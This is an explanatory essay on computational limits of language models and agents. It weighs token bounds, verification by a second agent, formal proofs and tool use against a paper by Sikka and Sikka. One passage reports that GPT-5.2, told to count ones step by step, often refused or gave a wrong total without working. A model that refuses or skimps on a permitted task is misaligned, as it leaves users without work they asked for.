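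These results do not refute the Sikkas' second reason, the limited token budget, and Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound helps quantify it. Suppose a task needs at least T steps, where T grows faster than N². A model that writes t tokens can do no more than a program with about (N + t)² steps. So (N + t)² must be at least T, which means t must be at least about √T − N, or roughly √T for large T.

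If a prompt has N = 1,000 tokens and a task needs N⁵ steps, then T is 10¹⁵. The model would have to write about √T, or 32 million, tokens, which would take more than a week at 49 tokens a second.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, give a rougher version of this bound. They assume that a pass takes about N² steps, so t passes take t·N², and t has to be at least T/N². But a pass over a long chain of thought takes more than a pass over the prompt, so the assumption fails once t is much larger than N. For N = 1,000, and leaving out constant factors, the two bounds compare as follows:

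| Steps needed (T) | √T | T/N² |
|---|---|---|
| N³ = 10⁹ | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| N⁴ = 10¹² | 1 million | 1 million |
| N⁵ = 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 1 billion |

The rougher bound is correct below N⁴, though weaker than it could be, but above N⁴ it requires more tokens than the argument can justify.

The constant factors make a big difference here, as they did for a single pass. For each new token, Llama-3.2-3B performs about 6.4 billion FLOPs plus 344,000 for every stored token. Over t tokens after a 1,000-token prompt, the total is 6.4 billion × t + 344,000 × (1,000·t + t²/2). The total reaches 10¹⁵ at about 59,000 tokens, which fits in the model's context window, so arithmetic alone doesn't rule out the task at that length.

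But a model could finish in 59,000 tokens only if it used every operation perfectly. The only general method proven to work is the simulation, which takes one token per step, or 10¹⁵ tokens here. At 49 tokens a second, that is roughly 650,000 years. Theory does not establish where the number of tokens needed falls between 59,000 and 10¹⁵.

The budget argument is much stronger for exponential tasks. Even under the square-root bound, a task that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) tokens. Counting constant factors as above reduces that by a factor of a few hundred, which still leaves trillions. Tomlinson and colleagues also point out that no polynomial number of tokens is enough for NP-hard problems unless P = NP.

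Like the Sikkas' theorem, the square-root bound applies only to tasks with a proven lower bound on time. Tomlinson and colleagues describe proven lower bounds above linear time as "virtually nonexistent" for specific problems of practical interest in P.

No fixed token limit lets transformers solve every problem, though. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that transformers can solve strictly more problems with even slightly more tokens. For example, with about N^1.01 tokens they can solve a problem that they cannot solve with any fixed multiple of N tokens.

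The proof starts from the two simulations. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer generating r tokens in about r³ steps, by a generous estimate. By the time hierarchy theorem, a Turing machine can solve more problems in r⁹ steps than in r³, and a transformer can match those r⁹ steps with r⁹ tokens. So r⁹ tokens are more powerful than r. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by adding filler to the inputs. A long chain of thought is short relative to a padded input, so if r tokens were as powerful as r^1.01, then r^1.01 tokens would be as powerful as r^1.02. Repeating this step would make r tokens as powerful as r⁹, which is a contradiction.

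### Tasks that need a token for every item

Some simple tasks also have lower bounds on the number of tokens needed to solve them. These bounds come from limits on how much information attention can gather in one pass, which are separate from limits on total time.

Tomlinson and colleagues assume that when a model produces a token, only a fixed amount of information can pass from any earlier part of the text to the rest. Under this assumption, they prove that three tasks each need a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. The first task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. The second is to find two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of some m. The third is the street problem. For a model that writes too few tokens, they construct two inputs that have different answers but look identical to the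 model at every step, so it gets one of them wrong.

The first task is surprising here because a single majority gate can do it, which puts it in TC⁰. The bound depends on the assumption about information, which describes how models seem to behave and does not follow from the design of a transformer. Some tasks need fewer tokens. For example, if each item in a list points to another and the model has to follow k pointers, k tokens are enough, however long the list is.

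They then tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 questions for each size. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance. At all three reasoning settings, it was almost perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the first two tasks at the largest size, and was right only about three quarters of the time on the first task's longer strings.

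Limiting the length of the reasoning had the predicted effect. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its answer with an exact number of words. On the second and third tasks, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on larger inputs, while 200 words brought it close to perfect even for 101 items. That is much less text than the model uses without a limit. Too tight a limit on reasoning length can thus make a model fail on an easy task. The number of tokens needed grows with the input, but slowly enough that the model can still handle inputs of this size.

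*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves similar bounds for models with hard attention. One task it covers is parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that each attention head attends only to those bits. If the chain of thought is too short, fixing a fraction of the bits determines the model's answer, even though changing any one of the remaining bits would change the correct answer. The number of tokens must therefore be at least proportional to the input length. The same holds for multiplying long numbers, finding the median of a list and the street problem.

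### What training finds

A proof that some transformer can do a task does not show that training will produce such a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this about their own simulation, whose weights they chose by hand. A limit that holds for all transformers, however, also holds for trained ones.

Parity illustrates the gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn. It is in TC⁰, and other researchers have constructed transformers that solve it in one pass, but models trained on long strings fail to learn it. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, which attributes this failure to the fact that every bit affects the answer. This makes the weights that work extremely sensitive to small changes, so training rarely finds them.

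Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with a chain of thought that gives the running parity after each bit. The models still succeeded when the chain included only every third result, but not when it was much sparser. Meaningless dots in place of the results helped far less, even when there were more dots than input bits. Extra passes are therefore of limited use unless the tokens carry information from one pass to the next.

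He and colleagues found the same dependence on content in larger models. In open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, erasing the chain of thought before the model answered lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. Part of the drop occurs because a finished chain often states the answer outright. Still, the models could not get the answer in one pass, which they should have been able to do if the extra tokens added nothing.

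*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that softmax transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete, even when restricted to those an idealized learning procedure would find. Real training is less reliable, and whether it produces useful chains of thought depends on the examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies training that rewards only the final answer, on the task of finding the end of a chain of linked points. Such training can lead a model to work through the chain step by step, but only with the right data.

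A model may also not use an ability it has. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count ones step by step in its answer, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. Yet it almost certainly counted correctly in its hidden reasoning, where its accuracy was near perfect.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether more realistic theory gives better predictions. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search program, which fills in digits one at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. Models that kept their context short by writing regular summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the full chain of thought failed once the chain passed a certain length. Raising their numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits, which earlier theory suggested would help, made almost no difference. Making the models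 larger helped, as Brösamle and Eckstein's construction had suggested.

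## Whether one agent can check another's work

Sikka and Sikka argue that using one agent to check another's output "will in general not work" on hard tasks. People who use such reviews hope that checking an answer will be easier than finding it, as it is with Sudoku. A completed Sudoku is quick to check, however long it took to solve, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once.

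### The argument about A₁ and A₂

The Sikkas consider an agent, A₁, that solves a problem P requiring at least n³ steps, and a second agent, A₂, that has to verify the solution within the usual budget of about N²·d operations. They argue that a reliable check would in general also take at least n³ steps, which is more than A₂ can perform.

The Sikka paper doesn't prove that last step. A lower bound on solving P isn't a lower bound on checking a solution, because the checker starts with a proposed solution, which the solver didn't have. Including A₁'s solution also makes A₂'s prompt longer than A₁'s, which gives A₂ a larger computational budget.

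The step is valid for some problems. Suppose P is a yes-or-no question and A₁ answers "yes" without giving reasons. If A₂ could always tell whether this was correct, it could answer the question itself, so checking must be as hard as solving. Much the same is true when there are only a few possible answers. If the answer is a single digit, A₂ could solve the problem by checking all ten, so one check must take at least a tenth as long as solving the problem.

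Checking can be harder than solving, and the Sikkas say it often is. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can always tell whether a given program will stop. This kind of gap arises only when a task has many correct solutions. If there is just one, a checker can solve the problem again and compare the results, which takes barely longer than solving it.

### Solutions that come with evidence

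In his comment on the Lobsters forum, Hillel Wayne called the A₁/A₂ argument a "bog-standard conflation of solving time and verification time". He wrote that a problem may take exponential time to solve but polynomial time to check, and that this is the best current understanding of NP-complete problems.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. A list of 60 numbers has 2⁶⁰ possible selections, or about 10¹⁸. If A₁ names a selection with the right total, A₂ only has to confirm that the numbers are on the list and add them up, which takes at most 59 additions. Subset sum is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

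Wayne's objection refutes the general claim, but it has limits. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time to solve. The definition of NP also guarantees a quickly checkable proof only when the answer is "yes". If no selection gives the right total, A₁ has no selection to show as proof, and most researchers believe that no kind of proof is short for every "no" answer. They write this as NP ≠ coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check.

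Evidence can also help in checking an ordinary computation, such as running a program for t steps. In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed that whoever runs the program can record the run in a redundant code, in which any mistake affects a large part of the record. A checker that reads a few randomly chosen places will then very probably notice if something is wrong. If the input is in a similar code, the checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of t. Writing the record takes longer than just running the program, but A₁ does that work. A task that takes n³ steps can therefore be checked in far fewer, even if it has no special structure.

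### Freivalds' algorithm

Matrix multiplication, one of the Sikkas' main examples, has a fast check that needs no evidence beyond the product itself. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977. To test whether A × B = C for three n × n matrices:

1. Choose a list r of n zeros and ones at random.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they are equal, start again with a new r.

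Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so a round takes 3n². The usual way of multiplying two matrices takes n³.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose A₁ makes a mistake in the last entry and reports a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). There are four possible choices of r:

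| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A round catches this mistake half the time, and it catches any other wrong matrix at least half the time. Each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one number in r. Changing that number from 0 to 1, with the rest of r unchanged, changes the difference between the two results in that row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values.

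A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the row-by-column method. Drawing the numbers in r from a million values instead of two gives about the same bound in a single round.

If A₂ is a language model, its prompt must contain all three matrices, so N is at least 3n². One round of Freivalds' check therefore takes no more multiplications than the prompt has tokens. The arithmetic also fits in a circuit of fixed depth, because each step multiplies many pairs of numbers at once and adds up the products. A₂ may still make multiplication errors, but neither the number of operations nor the number of sequential steps rules out the check.

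The rounds reduce the error because each one uses new random numbers. Asking the same model 20 times whether a product looks right doesn't do this, since a model that overlooks a mistake once may overlook it every time.

### The traveling salesperson

The Sikkas use the traveling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities, to support their claim about checking. Agent A₁ proposes a route, and agent A₂ has to verify that no other route is shorter. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities, which the paper rounds to 10¹⁷.

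How hard A₁'s work is to check depends on what A₁ has claimed. To check that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometers, A₂ confirms that it visits every city once and adds up 20 distances. This version of the problem is in NP. Checking that a route is the shortest of all is much harder, because A₂ has to establish that no other route is shorter.

A proof can sometimes rule out every alternative without listing them. For a drive from home to work, A₁ can supply a route and a number for each junction, meant to be its distance from home. A₂ checks that the number for home is 0 and that, for every street, the number at the far end is no larger than the number at the near end plus the street's length. If both conditions hold, the number can't rise faster than the distance driven, so no route to work can be shorter than the number at work. If A₁'s route has exactly that length, it is the shortest.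 A₂ checks each street only once, even though a city may have more possible routes than anyone could list.

A similar proof sometimes works for a round trip. Suppose four cities are at the corners of a rectangle 4 kilometers wide and 3 kilometers high, so that going around the edge takes 14 kilometers. If each city has a circle with a radius of 1.5 kilometers around it, the circles don't overlap. A round trip has to go from the edge of each circle to the city and back out, which takes at least 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 kilometers. It also has to cross the 1-kilometer gap between the two circles on the left and the two on the right at least twice, which adds at least 2 kilometers. So no route can be shorter than 14 kilometers, and A₂ can confirm this without looking at any other route.

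When there are more cities, the circles and gaps often give a total below the length of the best route. Exact solvers then add other kinds of lower bounds and split the problem into cases, each with its own bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially. Nobody knows of a kind of proof that is always short, and if one existed, NP would equal coNP.

For 20 cities, A₂ doesn't need such a proof. The Held–Karp method, which Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, finds the shortest route through n cities in roughly n²·2ⁿ steps. The best way to visit a set of cities and finish in, say, Rome doesn't depend on where the trip goes next, so the method finds the best path once for each set of cities and last stop, starting with the smallest sets, instead of recomputing it for every full route.

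| Cities | Possible routes | Held–Karp steps | Distances to add for one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ | 20 |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10¹² | 30 |
| 40 | 1 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 40 |

A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish the 20-city case in under half a second. The prompt must contain 190 distances, and one pass of Llama-3.2-3B over 190 tokens takes about 1.2 trillion FLOPs, nearly 3,000 times the number of steps Held–Karp needs. It seems very unlikely that training would produce weights that carry out the method in one pass, but the operation count doesn't rule it out. For 40 cities, the same computer would need about 20 days, so with enough cities the method does require more steps than any model can perform.

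Solvers that use lower bounds have solved much larger problems. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The work took about 136 years of processor time, and the team later published the data for the proof with a program that checks it. Other problems of this size may be too hard to solve, because the difficulty depends on the arrangement of the points as well as their number.

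The Sikkas exclude methods like this. For their figure, they assume that A₂ has to work "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations", and therefore has to compare the route with all the others. Under that condition, the example shows only that comparing all the routes is slow. The condition also bars A₁ from making A₂'s job easier by supplying a lower bound. It arguably doesn't exclude Held–Karp, though, which is exact and uses no precomputed bounds.

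The business problems on the paper's list work in much the same way. A₂ can check a crew schedule against the rules shift by shift. To check that a packing uses the fewest possible bins, it may be enough to add up the item sizes. If the items would fill 9.3 bins, no packing can use fewer than 10, so one that uses 10 is optimal. When a solution doesn't match the lower bound, A₂ can still report the gap between them. A delivery company may be satisfied to know that its route is at most 2 percent longer than the shortest one.

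### Checking every state of a program

Sikka and Sikka consider software especially relevant because writing and verifying it is one of the most common uses of language models. They cite model checking, in which a program checks every state a design can reach for rule violations. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the design, a problem known as state explosion.

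In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, uses traffic lights to explain what such a tool does. TLA+ is a language for describing designs. A state is one combination of colors, and a behavior is a sequence of states. An invariant is a rule that must hold in every state of every behavior, such as "at most one light is green".

Suppose all the lights start red, and each goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. A light may turn green only if no other light is green, but any number may be yellow. With 20 lights, the system can reach about 11.5 million states, which a computer can go through quickly. With 40 lights, it can reach about 23 trillion, though the description is barely longer. The Sikkas' argument about limited computation makes sense for this kind of task.

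Yet a few sentences can prove the rule that two lights are never green at once. No light is green at the start. A light turns green only when no other light is green, and none of the other changes makes a light green. The rule therefore holds whether there are 40 lights or 40,000. A₂ can check this proof by considering three kinds of change, without visiting any states. Real designs are messier. A suitable proof may be very hard to find, and a short one may not exist.

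If the rule is false, the evidence is simpler. A₁ can list the steps that lead to two green lights, and A₂ can follow them.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programming languages for writing definitions, claims and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Each has a kernel, a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. The kernel doesn't search for a proof or judge whether it sounds convincing.

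In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model hallucinates a proof, the checker rejects it and the agent must try again. A₂ can then be an ordinary program that does not use a language model. Sikka and Sikka recommend combining models with more rigorous systems.

Steven Levy's Wired article on the Sikkas' paper described Harmonic, a startup co-founded by Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, whose system Aristotle writes its output in Lean so that software can verify it. Harmonic began with mathematics and then moved into code. Levy noted that the method doesn't work for something like a history essay, since there is no mathematical way to verify one. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Harmonic now verifies C programs and hardware designs.

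A kernel can check proofs that few people would ever read in full. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and it took people months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The kernel checks all 13 million lines of that proof, including its 29,500 intermediate theorems.

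In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same approach to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing tests into general claims. For example, a test that runs a program on a billion inputs without a crash becomes the claim that no input will crash it.

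EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). During the project, which took a few weeks, Claude also found and patched bugs, but it could not prove some targets.

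The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so trying them one by one is hopeless. The proofs cover every input because they are based on what the code does at each point, as in the traffic light example. The Sikkas' reasoning about exhaustive verification would imply that nobody could ever check a claim about all of them.

Google DeepMind followed in November with security proofs for the code behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a team of agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel had checked it against an approved specification, the formal statement of what the code should do. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines whose correctness the kernel cannot check, or one for every 250 lines of proof. These lines contain the specifications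 and a description of how the processor behaves.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

The trusted lines can be wrong. Keles lists what people still have to examine after a kernel accepts a proof, including the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof assistant itself. He recommends naming the verified properties of a program instead of calling it "formally verified software". He also finds a bug report easier to trust than a proof of correctness, because a person can reproduce the one failure it describes. A proof covers all cases, and a mistake in any of its definitions can undermine it.

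A specification can be too weak to be useful. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The programmer also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input. The properties that Claude proved for the 123 libraries are similarly limited. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank page could still satisfy them, because it wouldn't crash. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a modeled RISC-V processor under a modeled version of Linux. EconoTimes points out that the libraries may have other bugs.

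*who watches the watchers* describes a failure outside the verified part of lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. The proofs cover those two operations but not the code that reads the structure of a ZIP archive. A 156-byte archive can list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip then tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The standard unzip program avoids the crash by first comparing the listed size with the actual file.

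Some properties are hard to define formally. Wayne gives the example of an app that recognizes birds, which nobody can prove correct without a formal definition of what a bird looks like. Similarly, if a person asks an agent to book a pleasant hotel, A₂ can check the dates and the price, but it has no formal definition of "pleasant" to check against. Other properties are hard to state in a particular tool. TLA+ has no direct way to state that a phone always uses less power in energy-saving mode, because the claim compares two behaviors and TLA+ checks each behavior separately.

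Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Agents can help with this too, but no kernel can confirm that a specification matches what somebody wanted.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used an arrangement close to the Sikkas' A₁ and A₂. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove facts about them. Since a proof is useful only if the translation is accurate, they first tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and then a second agent, which had not written the translation, reviewed the work. A function counted only if this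 agent accepted it. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers about 16 percent of CPython. The second agent can make mistakes, and the tests can miss differences between the translation and the original. But the work led to 418 bug reports, which people can check against Python itself. About 55 concern bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory when running ordinary code.

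## Agents with tools, and the remedy the authors propose

Lean's kernel is one of many ordinary programs, called tools, that an agent can run. Tools range from a calculator to a full desktop environment, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They matter here because the Sikkas' figure of N²·d operations covers only the model's own computation.

### How a tool call works

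A language model produces only text, so the program around it has to turn some of that text into actions:

1. The program puts the user's request in the prompt, together with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model writes a call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. Special tokens mark where the call begins and ends.
3. The program runs the tool and waits for it to finish.
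4. The program adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.
5. The model writes another call or a final answer.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes the same cycle and notes that "LLM agents" is a common name for models that use it to reach a goal. The formal definition of a tool in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) includes a memory that can hold the user's data from the start, so the data never have to pass through the prompt.

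One common tool is a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces this idea to two papers from 2023, so it was well established when the Sikkas wrote their paper.

### Multiplying two matrices held in files

Suppose a user has two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in files. The user asks an agent to multiply them, save the product and report its largest entry. The request takes about 40 tokens, and the model responds with a few lines of Python:

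```
import numpy as np
A = np.load("A.npy")
B = np.load("B.npy")
C = A @ B
np.save("C.npy", C)
print(C.max())
```

The @ sign stands for matrix multiplication. With the row-by-column method, that line takes a billion multiplications and almost as many additions. A processor that does a billion operations a second finishes in about two seconds, and the model then receives a single number.

| | Model alone | Model with a code interpreter |
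|---|---|---|
| Matrix entries in the prompt | 2 million | None |
| Tokens to write | At least 1 million | About 60, plus the answer |
| Writing time at 49 tokens a second | At least 5.7 hours | A few seconds |

For a 40-token prompt and Llama's width of 3,072, N²·d is about 4.9 million. The product takes about 200 times as many multiplications, so by the Sikkas' reasoning the agent should fail. Their argument about A₁ and A₂ assumes that all of an agent's operations fall within O(N²·d), which is no longer true when the agent has a code interpreter. The agent's total computation is the model's passes plus the running time of the tools, and the length of the prompt doesn't limit how long the tools run.

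In this example, writing 60 tokens takes Llama-3.2-3B about 384 billion FLOPs, nearly 200 times as many as the multiplication itself, so using the model saves no arithmetic. The processor adds access to the files, exact execution, and loops that run until the job is done.

With larger matrices, the processor also supplies computation that the model lacks. The same program can multiply two 100,000 × 100,000 matrices. The arithmetic takes 2,000 trillion operations, which would take 23 days on the processor described above but only 40 seconds on a graphics processor that does 50 trillion operations a second. The Sikkas' argument is strongest for tasks like this one, where a code interpreter also helps most.

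### Evidence from mathematics problems

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, made a similar argument about tokens. Their example is a system of 1,000 linear equations. A program can solve it with one library call, which is equally short for a system of any size. Describing every operation in words would take a number of tokens that grows as n³, where n is the number of equations. They conclude that for any token budget, some problems can be solved within it using code but not by working through them in text.

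Their proof compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut that a text-only model might find. The budget also includes the prompt and everything the tool returns. A system of 1,000 equations has a million coefficients, so the advantage disappears if the user pastes them into the prompt instead of supplying them in a file.

Lin and Xu also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. One version could run Python and the other could only write text. They gave each version 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult competition problems. Only the version with Python solved 15.4 percent of the 512 problems, and only the text version solved another 1.8 percent. Python helped even on the problems that depended least on calculation, where the difference was about 9 percent.

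These figures count a problem as solved if any of the 256 attempts was right. They show that tools extend what a model can do at its best, but a user who asks once may not get the right answer.

### What the model still has to do

The model has to write the right program. If it writes `A * B` instead of `A @ B`, Python multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the result has rows (5, 12) and (21, 32) instead of the correct (19, 22) and (43, 50). The program runs without an error message and saves a matrix of the right size. A few lines of code for Freivalds' check could catch the mistake, but only if the model includes them.

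Choosing between `*` and `@` is no harder for large matrices than for small ones, so the number of operations in the task doesn't explain this kind of mistake. For other tasks, finding a suitable program is the hard part. A program that tries every route through 40 cities is as short as one for 10 cities, but it would never finish, so the model would have to choose a faster method, such as Held–Karp. If nobody knows how to solve a problem efficiently, there may be no good program to choose.

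The model must also read the result correctly. Python's NumPy library normally prints only the corners of a large matrix, or 36 of the million entries in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. If the model has to report an entry from the middle and doesn't request it separately, it may make up a value.

Finally, tools can't help with tasks that are infeasible for any computer, such as the worst cases of Petri-net reachability.

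### Models with external memory

Theoretical work shows that even a simple program around a model can remove the limit on a single pass. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory that stores pieces of text under names. In a minimal agent loop, a short program fetches a prompt from the memory, runs the model, stores the values in its output and fetches the next prompt.

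Schuurmans used it to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The machine has 15 states and two symbols. For example, if it reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0 in place, moves one cell right and goes to state B. The model receives the prompt for state A with the current symbol filled in, and outputs the symbol to write, the move and the next state. The surrounding program stores these, and the next cycle starts with the prompt for state B.

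The model only has to apply one rule at a time. It got all 29 cases right (there are 29 rather than 30 because one of the 15 states does the same thing for both symbols). The loop can therefore run any computation, given enough memory and time, although each call to the model does a limited amount of work. To make sure the surrounding program wasn't performing the computation itself, Schuurmans restricted it to simple text matching and updating a counter.

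This result contradicts the claim that an agent can do no more than one pass of its model. It appeared two and a half years before the Sikkas' paper, which doesn't cite it. The method isn't practical, though, because each step of the Turing machine takes a call to the model. At one call a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years. Schuurmans also described the model's behavior as "brittle". He couldn't get it to handle if-then-else instructions reliably and had to use a simpler form.

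The later paper *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) treats the result as weaker because it needs outside software to manage the memory. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses only the model's own growing text as memory. The model reads two symbols at the front of the text and adds one or two at the end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol. With the right instructions, a Llama 4 model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a universal system of this kind.

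Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from networks with random weights, after training a separate code to translate the symbols. Being able to run any program therefore requires no learning by the network itself. They infer that the failures other researchers report are not due to inherent computational limits. The proof doesn't support that inference for a model with a limited number of tokens, because it sets no limit on how long the computation takes.

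In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which tools extend what recurrent models can compute. These models keep a fixed amount of memory instead of rereading the text. Such a model needs at least 2ⁿ internal states to compare two strings of n bits, because it must remember the first string while it reads the second. With an unlimited tape to write on, one small model can compare strings of any length. A tool with a fixed amount of memory adds nothing in principle, because a somewhat larger model could do the tool's job internally.

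By that standard, even a laptop adds nothing, because its memory is finite, although a model would need about 128 billion extra bits of its own to replace a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Zubić and colleagues measure memory and prove nothing about running time, the subject of the Sikkas' argument, but they acknowledge that a finite tool may still make a computation more efficient.

### "Or an LLM-based agent"

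Theorem 1 states that "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent" will hallucinate on a sufficiently complex task. Elsewhere, Sikka and Sikka describe agents as systems that carry out tasks using an LLM, which would include agents with tools. The theorem is false for agents with tools, as the matrix example shows.

In their discussion, the Sikkas write that their work concerns individual LLMs and that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", a concession that is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In support, they cite Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of AI who argued that intelligence can emerge from parts that aren't intelligent themselves.

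By the Sikkas' own measure, though, two models working together shouldn't get much further than one. They do twice as much computation, and big-O notation ignores a factor of two. A group of models escapes the limit only if the number of calls can grow with the task. Once it can, a single model that an agent calls repeatedly escapes in the same way, because it makes no difference to the operation count whether the calls go to one model or to several. (In one experiment, a system of many small agents completed a task of more than a million steps without an error.)

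The products that the Sikkas list, such as OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, do more than call a model once and act on the output. The theorem would be about as sound for agents as for models if "LLM-based agent" meant a system that did only that. Vishal Sikka told Wired that components around the model can overcome the limit, which describes the listed products better than the theorem does.

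### Hila and other companion systems

In an interview with The Register, Vishal Sikka recommended pairing a language model with a system that checks its output. This is consistent with the argument about A₁ and A₂ if the checker is a conventional program, which can run for as long as the check requires.

His examples were AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Hila, a product of his own company, Vianai. AlphaFold isn't a very good example, because it is not a chatbot-style language model and its confidence scores come from the same neural network that makes the predictions. The paper cites a better one, AlphaGeometry2, also from Google DeepMind. In that system, a language model suggests points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a separate program derives the consequences by fixed rules.

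Vianai launched Hila in April 2023 as an assistant for investors. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the company said it had trained Hila's underlying model on verified data about large listed companies, including transcripts of their earnings calls. A later version is for finance departments. A company announcement in CRN India lists "Zero Hallucination" technology, with a trademark sign, among its features.

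Vianai itself claims that Hila makes no mistakes, though one of its executives has elsewhere described the rate of hallucinations as only "near-zero". Vianai says that when a question has a single correct answer, the model writes a database query and the database supplies the figures. This is the same arrangement as in the matrix example, with the same weakness. The database will return exactly what the query specifies, but the model may have written a query for calendar-year revenue when the user meant the financial year.

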